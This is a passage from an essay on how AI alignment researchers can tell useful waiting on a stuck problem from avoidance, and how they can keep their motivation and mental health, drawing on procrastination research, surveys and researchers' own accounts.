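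Darwin may have done better by Xu's standard than this suggests. His insight about breeders was a unit of progress, and his notebooks also contain an early theory about simple living particles called monads, which he soon dropped. But he had no sign that the pieces were about to fit together. Knowing that he succeeded also makes his patience easy to admire.

The commenter's broader complaint is harder to answer. Xu thinks unguided exploration is seldom useful, but Darwin spent five years on the *Beagle* without a theory to test, and what he saw there led him to his question. Xu does say he is describing one way to do one type of research, in which a person can write down a small case in an afternoon. He also allows for going back to the examples and thinking them over. Another reader asked whether days or weeks would be the right scale for computational complexity theory. A researcher who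 can't yet construct a toy case probably needs a longer limit than Xu's, but can still ask whether they have a product or only a feeling.

### Making room for play

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of Garrabrant's co-authors on *Logical Induction*, worries that constant pressure to be useful damages people's thinking. *Please don't throw your mind away* (2023) describes newcomers who feel that AI is an emergency and start studying out of duty. Some of their thinking is fake, as when they rehearse arguments from a blog post without noticing contradictions or making predictions. Urgent thinking can also be real, as when someone decides how they want the world to go and works backwards from there. But he thinks even real urgent thinking tends to drive out play, which doesn't have to be justified by its usefulness.

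By play he means something fairly serious, such as staring at a mathematical object until it looks unfamiliar, then changing it or asking why it has to be that way. For example, a circle is the curve whose points are all the same distance from a centre, and also the curve that encloses the most area for its length. One could ask whether both descriptions still pick out the same curves on a surface that isn't flat. He argues that people's sense of what is interesting contains information about what is worth thinking about that they can't get at just by asking themselves for it. One reader said urgency gets in the way because they ask whether a new idea helps with the goal as soon as it appears, when it is still half-formed, so almost none pass.

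In the essay, a newcomer objects that anyone who took this advice would goof off. Benson-Tilsen answers that people should still work hard and go deep, but shouldn't stop themselves when they start to doodle. He later added that turning down a two-year surfing holiday because alignment is urgent could be quite sane. He objected to people who can't see the use of something they are really curious about and so stop thinking about it.

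He also warns that having fun with mathematics because it helps you learn isn't the same as having fun. If he's right, applying Xu's test to every hour would end play. A researcher could apply it only to hours set aside for the stuck problem, though this compromise is untested. The evidence for play is also testimony. One reader said their best ideas had come when they felt least driven by guilt, and another said trying to force playful thinking had made things worse.

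### Avoiding a problem while working hard

A researcher can produce something every week and still be avoiding the problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AIs argue in front of a judge. He gets small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide whether humanity survives. If this happens across a field, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

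Wentworth's third character, Carol, is avoiding a hard problem, though Bob may not be. While working on latent knowledge, she notices that tampering with sensors can make a failure undetectable. She wonders whether she could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but she can't see how to begin and turns back to something easier within seconds. Afterwards, she might justify this by saying that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, or that her work is only meant for near-term AIs, which will then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

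Wentworth doesn't try to prove in this essay that most of the field is like Bob and Carol. He admits that he is speculating about what other people are thinking, and that this is unfair to them. He grants that the easy problems could be the right ones. An organiser of a conference he had praised replied that research on debate is vitally important.

Another difficulty with his account is that no reason Carol gives could clear her, since he says that someone who flinches from a hard problem will always find a rationalisation. Carol added an assumption, but so did Alex Turner when he was trying to define impact, and he later removed his. We can't tell whether Carol is avoiding the problem or simplifying it until we see whether she removes hers.

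The same choice comes up in the middle of a calculation. Xu quotes the mathematician Paul Halmos, who admired John von Neumann's courage. According to Halmos, when a search for a counterexample led to an ugly infinite series, many mathematicians would look for another counterexample, but von Neumann cheerfully carried on.

### Procrastination and deliberate delay

The psychologist Piers Steel defines procrastination as voluntarily delaying something you intend to do despite expecting to be worse off for the delay. Scientific American's *Procrastinating Again?* describes a lawyer who spent 40 hours putting off a task that would have taken about two minutes. Steel's *The Nature of Procrastination* (2007) combined 691 correlations and found that people procrastinate more when they dislike a task, when its reward is far off, when they doubt they can do it, and when they are impulsive.

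Steel and Cornelius König had put these influences into a formula, which Klingsieck's review *Procrastination* (2013) gives as

motivation = (expectancy × value) / (impulsiveness × delay).

Suppose a researcher has a 2 per cent chance of solving a stuck problem in three years, which would be worth 100 units. They could instead extend an old result, with an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit in a month. The stuck problem has the higher expected value, 2 units compared with 0.8. But if motivation is expected value divided by the delay in months, the extension is about 14 times as motivating. The exact figure means little, but the formula suggests that almost anyone with an open alignment problem will feel pulled towards something easier. Reluctance is therefore poor evidence that the problem is a bad one or that it is time for a break.

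By Steel's definition, a researcher who expects a break to help isn't procrastinating. Other psychologists have used the word more broadly. In 2005, Chu and Choi described "active procrastination", in which people put work off on purpose because they like working under pressure. Timothy Pychyl objected to the term. Klingsieck agrees with him that delay can be useful but procrastination can't, and uses "strategic delay" for cases where a person is confident that the benefits will outweigh the costs. This distinction clarifies the vocabulary but doesn't help much with Carol, who may be confident that her detour is worthwhile.

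Shin and Grant (2021), in *When Putting Work Off Pays Off*, count any intentional delay as procrastination if the person understands that it may have bad consequences. In two American experiments, they asked people to solve business problems and put varying numbers of funny YouTube videos within easy reach. People given a moderate number of videos came up with more creative ideas than those given few or many. They also surveyed employees at a Korean furniture company, where those who procrastinated more tended to be less efficient. Supervisors rated moderate procrastinators as the most creative, but only when the employees were interested in the work or their jobs called for new ideas.

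Shin and Grant define a moderate procrastinator as someone who starts making progress around the middle of the time available. An open problem has no deadline, so it has no such midpoint. Their explanation draws partly on Baird's experiment on mind wandering, which larger studies have failed to replicate. They also cite an older interview study that is more relevant to research, in which scientists used delay to avoid settling too early on a problem or a solution. One said that their impulses had often been wrong.

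### What six silent months can show

If a researcher has waited six months without an idea, it is tempting to conclude that they are avoiding the problem. To see how strong this evidence is, suppose that the wait is equally likely at the start to be fruitful or to be avoidance. A fruitful wait produces an insight at a constant rate of r per month, and avoidance never produces one. The chance that a fruitful wait stays silent for t months is then e^(−rt), and by Bayes' rule

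Pr(fruitful | silence) = e^(−rt) / (1 + e^(−rt)).

| Time without an insight | r = 0.2 (one every five months) | r = 1/12 (one a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 47% | 49% |
| Six months | 23% | 38% |
| A year | 8% | 27% |
| Eighteen months | 3% | 18% |

Six months without an insight should lower the researcher's confidence that the waiting is useful, but it is far from conclusive. The evidence is even weaker if people who avoid a problem still sometimes get ideas about it. With r = 0.2 and one insight every 20 months during avoidance, the probability that the waiting is useful after six months without an insight is 29 per cent rather than 23.

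Nobody knows r for a real problem, so after each month without an insight, a researcher can excuse more waiting by deciding that insights must come more slowly than they thought. They can prevent this by writing down a guess at r, and a date, before the wait begins.

They also can't tell from the calculation whether to give up, since that depends on what else they could be doing. In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, Raemon asks Jeremy Gillen how he would know when to stop. Gillen says he mostly judges by how excited he still is about the value of the research after imagining how outsiders would see it, or after arguing with people who disagree. Soares had similarly advised the team to pursue whatever source of hope felt most real. Gillen is wary of being stuck forever on intractable problems, but doesn't think he has reached the point of giving up on his own work.

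Excitement about a problem's value doesn't show that anyone can solve it, and a person can stay excited for years about a problem they never work on. Gillen's practice problems partly address this because they test his ability. Arguing with real critics is safer than imagining them, since imaginary critics can raise only objections the researcher has already thought of.

### Signs of a useful wait

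Since a researcher can always find a reason to wait, it makes more sense to judge the wait by what they did before and after it.

| Sign | What the researcher can show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Failed attempts from before the break | Partly tested, on short tasks |
| A stated question | A sentence written before the break | Proposed |
| A return date | A date that they kept | Proposed |
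| Attention to the hard part | Work on the original obstacle in the first days back | Proposed |

Preparation is the best-supported sign that waiting is useful. In laboratory studies, breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. Harvard Division of Continuing Education's *The Perks of Procrastination* describes another experiment by Shin, in which some people played Minesweeper or Solitaire for five minutes before thinking of business ideas. Raters judged their ideas 28 per cent more creative than those of people who started at once. People who played the games before hearing the task showed no gain. Knowing the problem therefore seems to matter, though the experiment doesn't show how much work a researcher should do before a break.

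The case for a stated question rests mostly on common sense. Participants in these experiments nearly always get a question from the experimenter, so the results don't show what happens without one. A written question gives the researcher something to compare new ideas with during the break. It also makes the researcher less likely to come back working on an easier question without noticing.

Leroy and Glomb tested plans for returning to unfinished work, but they did not test whether the plans helped people finish it. Here, a return date mainly limits how long a researcher can excuse a lack of progress by saying that insights are slow. Moving the date once may mean only that something else came up, but moving it three times should worry the researcher.

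Wentworth's story about Carol, and Steinhardt's admission that he used to finish the easy parts of a project first, suggest attention to the hard part as a sign of useful waiting. It may be the most informative of the four signs, because someone avoiding the obstacle will find it the hardest to fake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 per cent of people return to the obstacle after a fruitful wait, but only 20 per cent do so after avoidance. If a researcher with r = 1/12 returns to it after six silent months, the chance that the wait was fruitful rises from 38 to 71 per cent. Nobody appears to have checked whether any of the four signs separates useful waits from avoidance. That would require recording the signs for many stuck researchers and following them for years.

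### Two researchers, both away for three weeks

Mira and Owen, two imaginary researchers, both stop working on the camera example for three weeks. Neither has an idea about it in that time, which according to the table is almost no evidence either way. If a colleague asked, both would say they were letting the problem sit.

Before stopping, Mira spent eight days on the case in which one intruder controls both cameras, and she wrote down three rules that failed. She also wrote a return date and a question: "What could distinguish a diamond from an intrusion if every sensor reacts to both in the same way?" She comes back on that date and spends two days on the question. Her first thought is to add yesterday's reading:

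x₁ = d₁ OR h₁
x₂ = d₂ OR h₂

Swapping the diamond and the intrusion on both days leaves the readings unchanged, so a second day doesn't help by itself. She needs a fact that distinguishes the two, such as that an intrusion requires somebody to act. She now has a new counterexample and a narrower question, though she hasn't had an insight.

Owen read about the problem for an afternoon, saw that a single intruder defeated every rule he could think of, and closed the file without writing down a question or a date. When he returns, he builds a version with 20 cameras, each with its own hacker, and his program finds the diamond every time. It was bound to succeed, because when every camera has its own hacker, the diamond is the only variable that affects more than one camera. By the end of the week he has a working program and a chart, while Mira has half a page of notes, so someone who only counted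 products would prefer Owen's week.

Owen may still be warming up, as Turner was when he simplified the problem of impact. He can find out by spending the next two days on a version in which one intruder controls all 20 cameras. If he adds a twenty-first camera instead, he is probably avoiding the problem.

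## Keeping motivation and emotional balance

Mira handled her break sensibly, and after more than a month she has half a page of notes. If she goes on like this for a year, she may find it hard to keep working, however good her methods are. In most jobs, people regularly see signs that they are competent, such as a program that runs or a customer who comes back. A researcher with a pre-formal problem can go months without such a sign, and can't easily tell whether the problem is hard or they are bad at it. Many alignment researchers also believe that time is short and that a great many lives depend on the answer, so losing a month feels serious. The evidence on how people cope comes from a diary study of company employees, surveys of doctoral students and AI safety workers, and advice from researchers who stayed in the work.

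### Progress and mood

*The Power of Small Wins*, by Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer, reports on 238 people in 26 project teams at seven companies. At the end of each working day, for a little over four months on average, they described their mood, their motivation and one event that stood out, writing nearly 12,000 entries in total, according to Silicon Canals. They had made progress on 76 per cent of their best-mood days and 25 per cent of their worst, and had suffered setbacks on 13 per cent of the best days and 67 per cent of the worst.

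In the American Management Association's *The Worth of Small Wins*, Amabile and Kramer say that few progress events were breakthroughs, but that small ones often had a huge effect on how people felt.

Because people reported their mood and the day's events in the same survey, someone who felt cheerful may have been more likely to describe the day's work as progress. Mood probably affects progress too. In 2005, Amabile and other colleagues found in diaries from the same project that people in a better mood tended to think more creatively over the next day or two. A stuck researcher could therefore enter a cycle where a lack of progress lowers their mood and a low mood makes new ideas less likely.

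The employees in Amabile and Kramer's study also had projects with fairly clear goals, so they could usually tell when they had made progress. A researcher who finds a counterexample to their own definition has made progress, but it may feel like a setback. Adding the counterexample to a running list of results might help, though the study didn't test this.

### What surveys have found

Doctoral students are the most comparable large group that anyone has studied, since many spend years on one problem without knowing whether it will work out. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Emily Satinsky and colleagues estimated that 24 per cent had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17 per cent had those of anxiety. Sanna Bergvall and colleagues used Swedish prescription records to find out whether doctoral study worsens mental health. Before they started, future doctoral students used psychiatric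 medication about as often as other highly educated people, but by the fifth year their use had risen by about 40 per cent. So the work, or the conditions around it, probably does some harm, but the records can't separate the effect of being stuck from the effects of low pay or worry about the next job.

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, and his team surveyed people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other problems they considered very important. He discussed the results in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of those who answered, 68 per cent had trouble switching off from work, 60 per cent had imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) and 59 per cent had experienced burnout. Although 45 per cent had at least considered cutting back or leaving,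 very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

People who were struggling may have been more willing to answer. Even with a random sample of 80, the figure for burnout could easily be off by ten percentage points. The survey also had no comparison group, and other research jobs are hard too. When the journal *Nature* surveyed postdoctoral researchers in 2020, 51 per cent had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Nobody appears to have published a survey of alignment researchers alone, or compared those who are stuck with those who aren't.

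First-hand accounts suggest that the high stakes of AI safety work can contribute to burnout. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a resident at a Bay Area programme in summer 2026 who burned out quickly, apparently not from workload alone. People talked about AI at lunch, at home and at evening events, so the resident could never get away from it. A senior programme manager suggested that people burn out even without working the longest hours because stopping feels hard to justify when the stakes are so high.

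Greenberg argues that fear prepares people for short bursts of drastic action and is a bad state to stay in for years. He asks people to imagine a dial that controls their fear and decide where they would set it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, said she would turn hers well down, though not to zero. She also reports that some people in the survey became less anxious once they began concrete work. Concrete work is harder to find on a pre-formal problem, though a toy case may be concrete enough. Fear may also make the research worse, if Benson-Tilsen is right to worry that urgency drives out play.

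### Shrinking the task

In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky warns conscientious people against trying to make up for lost time with a heroic effort. A project may be late because nobody could have scheduled it, and the next step may feel frightening because it is a bad idea. He compares such people to Superman, who should fly away from an enemy with kryptonite and be useful somewhere else.

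In practice, this means changing the task until it is possible. When a sub-question came up at GiveWell, Karnofsky would ask whether to spend another hundred hours on it or write down a best guess and move on. When he sets an early deadline, his main aim is to have a better deadline by that date. In its first year, GiveWell planned to publish recommendations on five causes by Thanksgiving. He and his colleague worked through the night to finish, but the first came out on 6 December and the last in about May. He now prefers to aim for a little progress on 95 per cent of days.

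He also expects to waste time. He often takes about 11 hours to draft a 15-page document and writes nothing for five of them. After a day of video games, he can tell himself that his last five projects went the same way and finished on time. A beginner has no such record, so the same thought is much less reassuring.

A researcher who shrinks a task risks removing the hard part. Owen gave every camera its own hacker and could have made progress on 95 per cent of days without working on the obstacle. Mira could keep the single intruder and ask for only one fact that distinguishes an intrusion from a diamond. Karnofsky himself says these vices help people who are already careful and self-critical, and that he would give most people very different advice.

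### Practising on easier problems

Kwa's rule that people should practise on problems they can solve at least half the time is partly about learning. In the dialogue published by Bird Concept and colleagues, he adds that he had less fun working without concrete problems, and that the lack of them suggested the project was moving too slowly.

Easier problems also give researchers better evidence about their own ability. Suppose a strong researcher solves one in ten open problems, and a weaker one solves one in twenty. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be either should lower their estimate of being strong only from 50 to 43 per cent after five failures in a row. If they instead practised on problems that a strong researcher solves half the time and a weaker one a quarter of the time, five failures would lower the estimate to 12 per cent, but a strong researcher would fail all five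 only about 3 per cent of the time. Repeated failure on very hard problems is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, even though it feels conclusive.

The best success rate for learning may be higher than 50 per cent. In 2019, Robert Wilson and colleagues calculated that a broad class of learning algorithms improve fastest when about 85 per cent of their answers are right. However, those algorithms were learning to sort things into two categories, which is very different from research.

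Easy problems may not exercise the skill the researcher lacks. With a concrete computer science problem, for instance, someone has already done the deconfusion. Raemon's answer was to practise deconfusion directly and design a curriculum for it. A learner could start with confusions that other people have already cleared up, such as why you can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, and then compare their answer with the accepted one.

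### Expecting the cloud

Uri Alon, a biologist who trained as a physicist, thought he was a failure when every direction he tried during his doctorate led to a dead end. He says he stopped shaving and couldn't get out of bed. He felt unworthy of entering the university because he had learned Einstein's and Newton's results but not how they reached them.

Alon also studied improvised theatre during his doctorate, where teachers tell beginners from the start that they will get stuck on stage. He gives the same warning about research in his 2013 talk *Why science demands a leap into the unknown*. A scientist sets out from a question towards an expected answer, the experiments fail, and the scientist ends up in what Alon calls the cloud, where the basic assumptions no longer seem to work. He argues that at least one of those assumptions has to change for the scientist to discover something truly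 new.

Once a research group has a name for this stage, a student can tell a supervisor "I'm in the cloud" without confessing to personal failure. The supervisor can reply that this is normal and offer support. Alon cites psychological research in which fear and despair push people towards safe, conservative thinking, so the reassurance may help the student make progress on the problem as well as feel better.

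But people with hopeless projects end up in the cloud too. Alon came out of it and became a successful scientist, and audiences are much less likely to hear from those who didn't. A supervisor can honestly tell a student that people who make discoveries often get stuck, but it would be misleading to say that a discovery is therefore close.

### Judging the day and judging the project

Nanda tells researchers to expect dead ends, and *How I think about my research process* advises them to focus on the process and what they are learning. Luck has a large effect on whether an idea works, so researchers with this focus can count a careful test as a good day's work whatever the result.

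A researcher can follow a good process on a project that cannot succeed, though. Mira could set a goal of testing two new rules a week and meet it for years, even if no rule could work. Nanda's question about how much information she gains per unit of time gives some protection, but she may overestimate the answer because each failed rule does teach her something.

It seems better to judge each day by process and the project by a separate, periodic review. Every three months, for example, Mira could write down what her failures have ruled out and which approaches remain, then show the page to someone who has no stake in the project and is free to tell her to stop. Kwa's team got that kind of criticism only near the end. If the reviewer tells her to stop, she doesn't have to conclude that her days were badly spent.

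### Different people on the same team

Kwa said the experience had left him annoyed or angry, and he went looking for projects with better feedback loops in interpretability and in AI control (keeping AI systems safe even if they are misaligned). He hoped to work his way up from clean, tractable problems to mildly confused concepts, such as whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. Hebbar didn't share Kwa's frustration. He thought he was naturally more comfortable with open-ended problems, where researchers have to rely on an intuitive "spirit of the problem" in place of a definition. Gillen still found the most confused problems the most valuable to work on, because so few people worked on them.

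Temperament may not explain all of this. Kwa thought Hebbar and Gillen had spent more time with Soares, and Hebbar was excited about a direction of his own. Still, a researcher who has worked seriously on an open-ended problem for some months and dislikes it more each month has learned something useful about where they work best. Kwa's plan seems a sensible response, and it doesn't rule out returning to harder problems later.

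### Colleagues, mentors and funding

A colleague can interrupt a bad plan before you spend a month on it. Karnofsky recommends telling a manager or experienced peer when an argument isn't working, or even when you dread the next section for no obvious reason. At GiveWell, his colleague Elie always wanted to do things less thoroughly than he did. Karnofsky guesses that he worked about three times as fast as he would have alone. He says these conversations work only if the other person doesn't judge and isn't attached to the original goals.

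Meetings also need to happen often enough. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week to a full week with Soares every six weeks. Weekly one-hour meetings would take six hours over that period instead of about 20, but Soares said they would be a greater burden on him, perhaps because they would interrupt his other work. Under the old schedule, a question that came up just after a visit could wait five weeks. Someone less senior who is available every week might do more for morale, even if they know less about the problem.

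Short grants can make a reasonable pace look like failure. Suppose a researcher who is working well has one insight a year on average, at a constant rate. The chance of having at least one is 22 per cent during a three-month fellowship, compared with 86 per cent over two years. Many early positions in AI safety last about three months and end with another application, so a funder who wants results on that schedule will push people towards easier problems. Funders could instead ask short-term researchers for intermediate results, such as counterexamples and sharper questions.

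Some evidence from biology supports longer terms. In 2011, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives scientists years of support and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The institute's investigators produced many more highly cited papers and also more flops. The institute didn't choose its investigators at random, and it chose people who had already succeeded, so the study doesn't show that a beginner with a vague problem should get five years of funding.

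### When to get professional help

The advice above is for ordinary discouragement, which is usually limited to the work and eases during a good weekend or after a small success. Signs of depression include low mood or a loss of interest in almost everything, for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Sleep and appetite often change, and people may feel worthless or be unable to concentrate. Anyone who notices this pattern, or who can no longer manage daily life, should see a doctor or a therapist. Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm should contact emergency services or a crisis line immediately.

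Alon's story shows how easily depression can be confused with "the cloud", his term for being lost in the middle of a research problem. A supervisor whose student can't get out of bed and feels unworthy should do more than tell the student that they are in the cloud.

Someone who feels hopeless about AI may think that treatment can't help because the danger is real. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests comparing when the hopelessness and the depression began. A person who had thought for years that the odds were bad, but had felt fine, has reason to look for another cause of the depression. Knowing the cause can be useful in treatment, but nobody needs to find it before asking for help.

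It may be worth looking for a therapist who knows AI safety. Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist whose clients work in the field, says in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* that they have problems highly specific to it, beyond fear of catastrophe. Greenberg points out that therapists often ask anxious people to weigh the evidence for their fear, which doesn't help someone who has already weighed it and still thinks the danger is serious. But any competent therapist can treat depression, so a person who is getting worse shouldn't wait for a specialist.
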